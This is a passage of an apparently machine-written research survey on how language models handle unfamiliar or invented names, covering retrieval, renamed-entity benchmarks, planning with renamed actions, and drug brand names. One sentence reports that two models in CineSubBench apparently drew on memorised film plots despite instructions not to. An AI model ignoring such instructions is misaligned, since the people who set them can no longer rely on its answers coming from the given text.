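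The definition lowered perplexity on the new entities by 24% to 33%, compared with 7% to 19% on a separate set of popular entities. This suggests that the models lacked information about the new entities and could use it when they received it. However, part of T5's gain did not depend on that information. A randomly chosen entity's definition lowered its perplexity on the new entities from 19.4 to 17.3, while the correct definition lowered it to 13.6. Random definitions raised the other two models' perplexity.

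### A definition in the context or in the weights

Developers can give a model information about a new entity by putting it in the context or by training the model on it. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* They wrote 170 multiple-choice items about television programmes, natural disasters and invented people. Each item should be easy for someone who has read the entity's definition. One definition describes *Dracula* as a horror drama serial, and the model has to complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" rather than an option such as "athletic".

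In one condition the definition came just before the item. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the definition and then gave it the item alone. Onoe and colleagues report the following accuracy:

| Model | No definition | Trained on definition | Definition in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 34.1 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| T5 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 32.9 | 64.7 | 64.1 |

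Training on the definition worked about as well as supplying it in the context for two of the three models, but it had side effects. GPT-Neo's accuracy on items about similar entities fell from 34.1 to 18.3. Supplying the definition in the context does not change the weights, so it cannot cause this kind of damage.

The two methods differed far more on 1,000 sentences from the 2022 dataset, which require less obvious inferences. With the definition in the context, GPT-Neo's perplexity fell from 38.8 to 22.5. Training on the definition lowered it only to 36.8, and longer training made it worse. T5's perplexity fell from 17.0 to 12.4 with the definition in the context and did not improve with training. MEND, a method for editing single facts in a model's weights, raised GPT-Neo's perplexity to 48.6.

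Training mainly helped when the missing words also appeared in the definition. On 152 sentences of that kind, it lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1. The model apparently became more likely to repeat the definition's wording, but not much better at inferring what followed from it. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and were trained on a single sentence about each entity. A model whose pretraining data mentions a new entity in thousands of varied documents may learn much more about it.

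The same experiment helps to separate missing information from a failure to use it. If a model got an item wrong without the definition but right with it, it had been missing information. But even when given the definition, GPT-Neo got 40% of the multiple-choice items wrong and T5 got 26.5% wrong, although they then had most of the information they needed. It is unclear whether the new names caused these errors, because the experiment had no matching items about familiar entities. The models may have been poor at such inferences whether or not the names were new.

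### Finding documents about unfamiliar entities

In practice, the text about a new entity often comes from a search system, which can fail before the language model reads anything. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, tested systems that received only a question. Some searched Wikipedia or a large collection of questions and answers, while others had to rely on parametric knowledge. The researchers sorted the test questions by their relation to the training questions. The figures below are the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions:

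| System | All questions | Rewordings of training questions | Questions with a new entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, with search | 53.1 | 78.9 | 47.7 |
| T5, 11 billion weights, no search | 36.6 | 81.5 | 12.6 |
| BART, no search | 26.5 | 76.3 | 3.4 |

T5 answers questions without search, while FiD writes an answer from several Wikipedia passages. T5 did slightly better than FiD on rewordings of questions it had trained on, but it could answer few questions about new entities, and more than half of its answers to those had also appeared as answers in training. FiD scored only about 5 points lower on questions about new entities than it did overall.

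Liu and colleagues then reversed the usual renaming test. In 100 questions for which the search had found a passage containing the answer, they replaced the new entity with a familiar one, in both the question and the passages. Of the 100 answers, 73 stayed the same and only three changed from wrong to right. Some of the other changes came from faulty replacements. If unfamiliar names had been lowering FiD's accuracy, more wrong answers should have become right.

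An entity counted as new in this study if no training question mentioned it. Such an entity, for example a song from the 1980s, could still have appeared often in pretraining text, so the result may not hold for entities that did not exist when the model was trained.

Search can also depend on familiar names. Keyword search methods such as BM25 rank passages by the words they share with the question, so they can match a name without any prior knowledge of it. Learned search models instead convert questions and passages into lists of numbers and compare those. They are built on pretrained language models, so they may represent a rare name poorly.

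*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared keyword search with DPR, a learned model trained on Natural Questions, using plain factual questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Keyword search put a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for 72.0% of the questions, and DPR did so for 49.7%. On questions about whom someone had married, the scores were 89.7% and 35.6%. DPR did well with the most common names and much worse with rare ones.

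But DPR could learn to search for names it had not trained on. The researchers trained it further on birthplace questions in which no part of any name also appeared in the test. Its score on such questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to the 75.3% for keyword search, so the original weakness came partly from unfamiliar kinds of question. The extra training also lowered DPR's score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

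Later models have largely closed the gap with keyword search. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, and three newer learned models scored between 70.8% and 72.4%, compared with 71.2% for keyword search. Adding a stored representation of each entity raised one of these models' scores from 71.0% to 76.8%. Software builds each representation from passages that mention the entity, so developers can add new entities without retraining the model. This method could work well for new entities, but the test covered rare entities that were already in Wikipedia.

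Some entities remain hard for search models to find. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) drew random entities from Wikidata and checked whether learned search models ranked them highly for related topics. Contriever, one of the weaker models, put the right entity in the top 50 of 800 only about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The standard was loose because any direct link in Wikidata counted as relevant, so a search for Romanesque architecture, for instance, was supposed to find one particular church. Adding background text from Wikipedia to the documents improved results on three conventional benchmarks, but a newly founded company may have no such text yet.

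Search models may also favour answers they have memorised. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight learned search models pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. A search model's preference for one sentence tended to increase with the probability its underlying language model assigned to that sentence's answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. A question whose correct answer is a new company might therefore bring up documents about an established competitor. Avigad and colleagues suggest that the bias could bring up outdated answers, but they did not test this, and their sentences were short templates with one-token answers. If this happens with real documents, a language model that faithfully follows the retrieved text could still give the old answer.

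### What else changes after the cutoff

When recent models are tested on events after their training cutoff, missing knowledge can easily be mistaken for trouble with new names. In Lai and Huang's experiment with false news passages, models adopted false answers more often for events after their cutoff than for events before it. For three of the five models, the rate after the cutoff was close to the rate for earlier events they could not answer questions about, so missing knowledge would be enough to explain their results. For GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, the rate after the cutoff was clearly higher than for those earlier events, possibly because these models knew enough about the earlier events to doubt a false passage even when they could not give the right answer.

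New events also often involve familiar names. A report on an election may mention only politicians and parties that appear thousands of times in a model's training data, even though the result is new. Unfamiliar names would explain little of a drop in performance on questions about such a report. A new research paper may contain unfamiliar names, but questions about it may require reasoning that does not depend on them. This may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues found a drop after the cutoff on one kind of question but not another.

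Later documents can also differ in type and labelling, so a lower score on them may not be due to new names. An early version of Graehl's tagger scored 86.4 on clinical and legal documents but only 42.5 on newer judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Graehl suspected that the main cause was a mismatch in how people and models had labelled the two sets, followed by the type of document and too little training data, but did not test these explanations separately.

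A cleaner test would apply the paired design to recent documents, testing models on each one with its new names and again with familiar names of the same type. Liu and colleagues came close to this in 2021 with 100 replacements. The version of LiveFact with fictional names does something similar with news from November 2025, but it replaces familiar names with unfamiliar ones.

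## Do models of 2025 and 2026 do worse with invented names?

Two studies have applied the paired design to recent models, and their results conflict. In October 2025, Gu and colleagues found that models did much worse with invented names when they had to find the relevant documents themselves, but no worse when they received all the documents they needed. In September 2026, Tighidet and colleagues always gave models the whole document, yet all nine models did worse with the invented version on reasoning questions whose answers changed. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the conflict.

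### One set of facts with two sets of names

Gu and colleagues started from Wikidata, which stores facts as links between entities, such as Ryan Reynolds and his birthplace, Vancouver. They took a densely connected part of this network and gave every named entity a new name of the same type. Ryan Reynolds became Derek Veylan, and Vancouver became Metronis. They moved all dates by the same amount, which kept the order of events and the time between them. They left out populations and physical measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under a new name.

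The language model wrote the invented version of each document first, because it might have added memorised facts about Vienna when writing about Austria, but had none to add about an invented country. The researchers also asked the model which real entity each invented document was based on, and dropped every document whose entity it identified. The final collection had 6,290 documents in each version.

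The first task has 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts from different documents. For example, one question asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan. The score is again called F1, but here it measures how many words the answer shares with the expected answer, so a partly matching answer gets partial credit. In the second task, page navigation, a model starts on one page and must reach another by following links.

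### When the model has to find the documents

The researchers asked the questions under four conditions. The model received no documents, the results of one search, or the results of several searches that alternated with steps of reasoning. In the fourth condition, it received ten documents that included all the ones it needed. The table shows F1 with real and then invented names:

| Documents | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
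|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 → 0.2 | 19.4 → 0.6 | 17.1 → 1.6 | 21.6 → 1.8 |
| One search | 49.8 → 24.4 | 37.3 → 17.2 | 41.0 → 20.2 | 43.5 → 22.1 |
| Several searches | 54.3 → 38.1 | 46.8 → 38.3 | 30.7 → 18.4 | 38.3 → 23.6 |
| All that were needed | 88.1 → 90.1 | 75.4 → 80.3 | 66.4 → 76.7 | 73.6 → 82.8 |

The gap of about 20 points without documents shows only that the models remember some facts about the real world, because nobody could answer the invented questions without the documents.

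A single search raised all the scores but widened the gap slightly, to between 20 and 25 points, partly because the top five results included about 56% of the needed documents with real names and only 45% with invented ones. The search system used a language model to index the documents, and that model may also have handled unfamiliar names less well. Missing documents also do less harm when the names are real. If the search finds the page about Reynolds but not the one about Vancouver, a model may have memorised whom the city is named after, but it can't have memorised this for the invented name Metronis.

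Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap to 16.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 8.5 for Gemini, because both models gained far more with invented names than with real ones. The gap also narrowed for the two GPT-OSS models, but mainly because their scores with real names fell. Gu and colleagues explain that these models struggled with the answer format the method requires.

When the models had all the documents they needed, they no longer did worse with invented names. Three of the four did clearly better with them, though GPT-5-mini's 2-point advantage could be chance. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge about real entities interfered with the models' use of the text.

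### Finding a route between pages

In the navigation task, six models each had up to 30 steps to reach the target page. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links on each page, it succeeded in 50.8% of the tasks with real names and 19.8% of those with invented names. Across the six models, the gap ranged from 15 to 31 percentage points.

The gap between real and invented names shrank to between 9 and 22 points when the models could also read the text of the pages. The text raised success rates by 9 to 14 points with invented names, but by less than 6 with real ones, because with real names the models already had other information to use. While navigating to the page about the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that the Ghent page probably links to pages about Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When only links were visible, GPT-5-mini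 mentioned something from outside the visited pages in 48% of its steps, and Gemini in 60%.

This is a sensible way to navigate, and a person would do the same. Unlike the questions that come with all the documents, the navigation task never gives the model everything it could use. A lower score with invented names therefore does not show that the model misread anything.

### The same article with its details changed

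The 100 Wikipedia introductions in MemoReason cover well-known subjects such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, and each has 12 questions. Some ask for a fact stated in the text, and the others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or other inference. For a third of the questions, the right answer changes when the details of the document change. For another third it stays the same, and for the rest the model should reply that the document does not contain the answer. Each document also has ten invented versions, so there are 1,200 questions about the real documents and 12,000 about the invented ones.

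The table gives accuracy on all the questions, followed by the number of points lost on reasoning questions whose answers change:

| Model | Real | Invented | Error ratio | Loss on changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 1.78 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 1.53 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 1.36 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 1.34 | 7.0 |
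| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 1.25 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.11 | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 1.28 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.06 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 1.09 | 7.8 |

Overall, the models lost a modest 1.3 to 5.3 points, because the change of details barely affected many of the questions. On reasoning questions with changed answers, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, which is more than chance would explain. Judging by the published error counts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 3% of these questions wrong with the real documents and 11% with the invented ones.

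Accuracy generally fell most, by 7 to 16 points, on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or dates. It also fell on questions that only required finding a stated fact, and this drop was statistically significant for six of the nine models.

When the right answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models did clearly worse on the reasoning questions. These documents were just as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the larger drop. Perhaps it is harder for models to produce an answer that is an invented name or an altered number.

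Some of the expected answers may also be wrong. When an answer changes, software computes a new one for every version, and a mistake in the rule would cause correct responses to be marked wrong. Reviewers checked every document, and one audit found and corrected 15 faulty questions. Any remaining faults would mostly affect the questions with changed answers. They would also lower the scores of strong and weak models by similar amounts, as in the table, but a general effect of familiarity could do the same.

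GPT-OSS-120B's errors may come from problems with particular questions. With the real documents, it correctly answered all 100 fact-finding questions whose answers change. It got 7.8% of the invented versions wrong, and the width of the confidence interval implies that these errors were concentrated in a few questions that it missed in most of their ten versions. Those questions may have faulty answers, or their passages may be hard to follow without background knowledge. Having people answer the invented versions would help distinguish between these explanations.

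### What kind of mistakes did the models make?

Each of the nine models gave the real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of its errors on reasoning questions with changed answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this was about six of 325 errors.

Replacing every name might have prevented the models from recalling the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues therefore tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Even then, only 2.0% to 3.2% of errors repeated the real answer. A model could still have used a remembered number partway through a calculation, which a check of the final answer would miss.

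More reasoning did not close the gap either. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Real | Invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Medium effort gave the best accuracy with both kinds of document. The gap between them showed no sign of shrinking as effort increased, though the differences between the three gaps could be due to chance. Similarly, the version of OLMo that reasons before answering was 15.0 points more accurate than the ordinary version on real reasoning questions and 12.6 points more accurate on invented ones. Among automatic judges, however, the version of Qwen that reasons at length was much less affected by substituted names.

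Tighidet and colleagues also tested seven models with only some of the details replaced. In six of them, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the details were new, then recovered slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 91.88% at 80% replacement and rose to 92.30% when all the details were new. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should fall steadily as more details are replaced. A document that mixes real and invented details may be harder because it contradicts what the model knows about the remaining real entities. But the recoveries were all smaller than one percentage point, so the evidence for this is weak.

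### Were the names to blame?

To separate the effect of names from that of numbers and dates, Tighidet and colleagues changed each without the other for three models, using the 400 questions whose answers stay the same. The table shows the change in accuracy in points:

| Model | Only numbers and dates changed | Only names changed | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −0.6 | −3.8 | −4.6 |
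| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −4.5 | −1.7 | −4.0 |

Only one of the three models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, did clearly worse because of the names alone. Qwen3.5-35B was sensitive to the numbers and dates. None of the changes for OLMo-3-7B-Think was large enough to rule out chance.

These questions had the weaker effect to begin with. For questions with changed answers, the published error counts allow a rough comparison. They show how many errors three models made on arithmetic and date questions, out of 2,000 if the counts cover every question and version:

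| Model | Real names, new numbers and dates | Everything new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 209 | 189 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 631 | 491 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 656 | 680 |

Two of the models made more errors with the real names. If invented names had caused most of the errors, keeping the real ones should have prevented many of them. On arithmetic and dates, most of the loss therefore seems to come from the new numbers, which may contradict what the models remember, make the calculations more awkward, or expose faults in the expected answers.

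Names may matter more for the other inference questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 136 errors on these when everything was new and 98 when the real names stayed. However, some of these questions ask for a name, so keeping the real names may have left their answers unchanged, which would make them easier.

Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the gap was related to how often names appeared in the training data, which is public for OLMo. If memorised names caused the gap, it should be larger for documents about frequently mentioned entities. They found no clear relationship across the 100 documents for OLMo-3-7B-Think.

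### Why do the two studies disagree?

GPT-OSS-120B scored 9 points higher with invented names in SynthWorlds when it had all the documents, and 3 points lower in MemoReason. This is probably due in part to how the two papers treat numbers. SynthWorlds leaves out most quantities and moves every date by the same amount, and its questions require connecting facts but no arithmetic. MemoReason changes numbers and dates throughout, and half of its questions require arithmetic or reasoning about dates. Numbers cannot explain the whole difference, since GPT-OSS-120B also lost 7.8 points on simple fact-finding questions.

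The scoring also differs. Gu and colleagues counted shared words, so a model that answers "USA" when the expected answer is "United States" gets no credit. An invented country is less likely to have a second name, so this method could lower the scores with real names and make the invented version look easier. Tighidet and colleagues avoided the problem by having a language model check whether an answer that did not match exactly meant the same as the expected one. But scoring is unlikely to account for the whole reversal, because the same rule applied to GPT-5-mini, which gained only 2 points with invented names, and to GPT-OSS-20B, which gained 10.

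A third difference is where the real documents came from. The Wikipedia introductions in MemoReason probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so the models may have memorised whole passages as well as facts about the entities. The documents in SynthWorlds were new in both versions, because a language model had just written them. Memorised wording could therefore have helped models with the real documents in MemoReason but not in SynthWorlds.

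The kind of invented name also varies between studies. SynthWorlds uses names that look ordinary, such as Caleb Ardent for a person and Metrovale for a town. Tighidet and colleagues required names with no trace on the web, such as Tarvien Molquesp and Velanthor. The latter probably split into more tokens, which can lower accuracy by itself.

The instructions also differed. Gu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, while Tighidet and colleagues asked for a one-line answer and ran the GPT-OSS models at low reasoning effort. This difference probably matters less, because raising the effort did not close the gap for GPT-OSS-20B.

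Rescoring the SynthWorlds answers with a judge that accepts alternative names would help settle the question. So would changing only the names in MemoReason and using the questions whose answers are names. Until both tests are done, the two studies give better evidence that current models do worse when many details of a familiar text change than that they do worse when only the names are unfamiliar.

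### Stories with renamed characters

Several studies from 2026 tested newer models on longer or subtler material by renaming the characters in films and television dramas. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, studied mock politeness, speech that is polite in form but hostile in intent. In one scene from the Chinese drama *Empresses in the Palace*, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark implies the child is not his.

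The models answered multiple-choice questions about what a speaker meant, what a listener privately concluded, and whether the politeness was sincere. For 508 of these questions, Kang and colleagues made two renamed versions that kept the dialogue and the characters' ranks and relationships. The table gives accuracy with the original names and the average for the renamed versions:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Change |
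|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.17 | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.66 | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22 | 32.48 | −3.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 58.27 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B with special training | 63.39 | 64.07 | +0.69 |

The last model, which had been trained on an expert's interpretations of the same drama, lost no points. The smaller losses are uncertain, because a change of 3.5 points is only 18 questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.1 points with one set of new names but 2.0 with the other. Qwen3.8-Max lost almost 10 points with both sets. It may have learned from plot summaries who was scheming against whom, which is useful because each scene stops before its consequences become clear. The renaming test did not include GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the original scenes.

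In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) had models describe a film's story from its subtitles alone. Changing the central characters' names lowered the scores of all five models tested, but the loss was clear only for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.48 on a scale from 1 to 5) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.35). Subtitles omit the action and do not identify the speakers, so a model that recognises the film can fill in what is missing from memory. The loss suggests that these two models used memorised plots despite instructions not to, perhaps without any sign of it in their answers.

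*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models on several benchmarks before and after replacing names with typed placeholders. The models with the best original scores had the largest drops. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all five models did as well or better with placeholders. One explanation is that familiar names had prompted false answers. However, a placeholder can remove information that the question needs, such as "Europe" in a question about a European country.

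Another test with recent models found almost no effect. *STAGE* (2026) used 5,010 questions about 151 film screenplays, with a search system to supply excerpts. Invented names changed accuracy as follows:

| Model | With excerpts | With the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5 → 61.2 | 18.9 → 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6 → 60.8 | 19.8 → 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2 → 61.8 | 19.5 → 16.4 |
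| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 → 61.4 | 11.2 → 9.8 |

All of these differences could be due to chance. Even when the search found none of the scenes a question needed, the four models did no worse with invented names. In SynthWorlds, by contrast, the gap was largest when documents were missing.

The renaming in STAGE may have left too many clues. When models were given only a question with invented names, they scored close to zero in SynthWorlds but answered 10% to 17% correctly in STAGE. They could therefore either guess the STAGE answers or recognise the films from the events in the questions.

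## Does renaming matter in mathematics, code, planning and medicine?

Renamed articles and film scripts test how a model reads about particular people and places. Problems in mathematics, programming and planning also contain names, but solving them should require no facts about the people or things named. If accuracy falls when the names change, models are sensitive to names beyond reading tasks. The cause may not be a memorised entity, though, because many of the "names" in these problems are ordinary words or commands. Medicine differs because many medical questions do depend on facts about a particular drug.

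### First names and numbers in word problems

Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, tested two fairly small models, Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J. Each prompt had five solved examples followed by a question, and the researchers replaced people's names with others from a list of 4,250 first names. The tasks included bAbI, a set of tiny stories (Alice takes a ball to the kitchen, and the model has to answer where the ball is), and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows Flan-T5-XL's accuracy when the names changed in both the examples and the question:

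| Task | Original names | Best names | Worst name |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 12 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| bAbI 14 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| bAbI 16 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 11.3 | 10.1 |

Goodarzi and colleagues report that changing names shifted scores by −2.7 to +8.0 points on bAbI (the −2.7 comes from the separate questions they used to choose the names) and by less than 1 point on GSM8K. These figures are for the best and worst names they could find, so an ordinary name change has a smaller effect.

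Even the +8.0 gain may have little to do with the names themselves. It comes from taking the majority answer across ten good names, and combining ten answers can raise accuracy whatever the names are. The method also put the same name into every example, and this repetition may have helped, since even the worst name beat the original names on bAbI 16. The GSM8K result is weak evidence of robustness because a model that gets nine in ten problems wrong has little accuracy to lose.

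Goodarzi and colleagues could not explain the differences by how common a name was, how many tokens it had or how predictable it made the prompt. Entity knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because stored facts about people called Douglas do not help a model work out how many lollipops Douglas gave away.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of changing names and changing numbers on more capable models, including GPT-4o. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 problems. When they changed only the names (of people, places, foods and currencies), a model's average accuracy stayed close to its score on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered the average for almost all the models, and changing both lowered it further.

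They found it concerning that scores varied at all when only names changed. But scores on sets of only 100 problems vary by chance. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores out of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. With both names and numbers changed, the range was just over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Variation of this size doesn't show that any particular names are harder.

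One reason numbers matter more may be that some models had seen the GSM8K problems in training, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect. A memorised answer remains correct when Sophie becomes Anna but not when 20 lollipops become 35, so changing names cannot reveal this kind of memorisation. New numbers also seemed to hurt performance more than new names on MemoReason's arithmetic and date questions.

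### Swapped functions in Python

In Python, `len` counts the items in an object and `print` displays a result. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so the code to display the length of `x` changes from `print(len(x))` to `len(print(x))`.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from public code and above each one added a line that swapped two built-in functions the code used. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to the corrected code. Every model gave the wrong version the higher probability in every case, so accuracy was zero.

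Accuracy was zero everywhere, so a larger model could do worse only by preferring the wrong version more strongly. This happened in Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, changed little with size, and the larger of two OpenAI Codex models did better than the smaller. The title's claim therefore holds for some families of text models but not for language models in general.

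The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would give 50%, but Anthropic's two Claude models got 10% to 18% right and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got less than 4%. Hints over several turns did not lead the OpenAI models to the right code. Since the original functions came from public websites, the models may have seen some of them in training, which would have made the wrong versions closer to the training data than the right ones. GPT-4 was among the newest models in early 2023, so its failure is not evidence that current coding models fail too.

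This test gives new meanings to the familiar names of built-in functions, so the model has to follow a definition in the context against a strong habit. That makes it closer to a knowledge conflict than to renaming in the usual sense, which uses unfamiliar names. Calling the counting function `zorp`, for example, would not create this conflict. Built-in functions are also not named entities.

### Stacking blocks under other words

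A planning problem gives a starting position, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the task is to find a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a hand rearranges blocks using four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The hand can hold one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top.

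Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but renames the actions and conditions. In the version in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A model may attack an object only if "Province" (nothing is on top of the block), "Planet" (the block is on the table) and "Harmony" (the hand is empty) are all true. After the attack, "Pain" is true of the object, which means that the hand is holding it. The plan for putting block A on block B, "pick up A, stack A on B", becomes "attack A, overcome A from B". The prompt includes every rule, so the model still has all the information it needs to solve the problem.

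Earlier models could barely solve the renamed problems. *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 with misleading words and 12 of 600 with random strings. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, did far better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings.

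Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the words gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the action and relation names replaced by meaningless strings:

| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

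The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length, so apart from chance, the change in wording must explain why the model solved 11 fewer problems. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that broke the rules. It may still have solved 40% because the problems were easy, and about one in eight problems in the set they came from was already solved at the start.

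### Which words make planning harder?

The choice of replacement words can matter as much as the replacement itself. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open model that writes long chains of reasoning. It solved 96% of ordinary four-block problems, but 35% when the usual terms were replaced with the standard misleading words. With 14 other sets of replacement words, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%.

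QwQ did worst when the new words were related in some other way, such as "plant" and "harvest" or the stages of a court case, and better when they were unrelated. The researchers infer that connected words make it harder for the model to set aside their usual meanings. As in the entailment tests with famous names, unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the poor results.

Random strings unexpectedly led QwQ to recognise the puzzle as Blocksworld and translate the strings back into the standard actions. It did this after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. A model can therefore score well with random strings partly because it has seen the puzzle before.

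The strongest models now lose much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some of them with hundreds of blocks. They then replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. The table shows how many problems each model solved:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Loss | Blocksworld only (of 45) |
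|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% | 34 → 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% | 35 → 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% | 21 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% | 28 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% | 19 → 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 3 → 0 |

Even when random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many problems as the best conventional planning program in the comparison, which solved 234 and is unaffected by names. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified the hidden puzzle in four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, but never in the other four. Recognition does not explain its success, however, because it solved only seven fewer problems in each group after the renaming. It also used many more reasoning tokens with random strings and sometimes reached its token limit, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

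The action name "pick up" is useful because its ordinary meaning suggests what the action does and when it is possible. A model that loses accuracy without such names was relying on word meaning rather than on facts about an entity. Mystery Blocksworld also replaces the names with words whose ordinary meanings are misleading.

### Two names for the same drug

Most medicines have a generic name and one or more brand names. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 multiple-choice questions from two medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions where the replacement caused an error or ambiguity.

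Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name, such as "acetaminophen" with "Tylenol", changes only the label. The right answer to the exam question stays the same, and everything a model has learned about the drug's effects and dangers still applies. Lost or conflicting facts therefore cannot explain a lower score, although they can when researchers substitute a different person or place.

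Accuracy nevertheless fell by about 4 points on average across 23 models. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. Gemini 1 Pro improved by 4 points. Some of the scores look doubtful, such as the 97% reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is well above GPT-4o's score, but the losses are consistent across the open models with at least 7 billion parameters.

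When asked directly, the larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time, but they did not always make full use of this link in exam questions. One likely reason is that brand names are rarer in training text. In Dolma, a large public collection of such text, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Models may have learned more about a drug under its generic name than under its brand name, a problem that also arises with alternative names for people and places.

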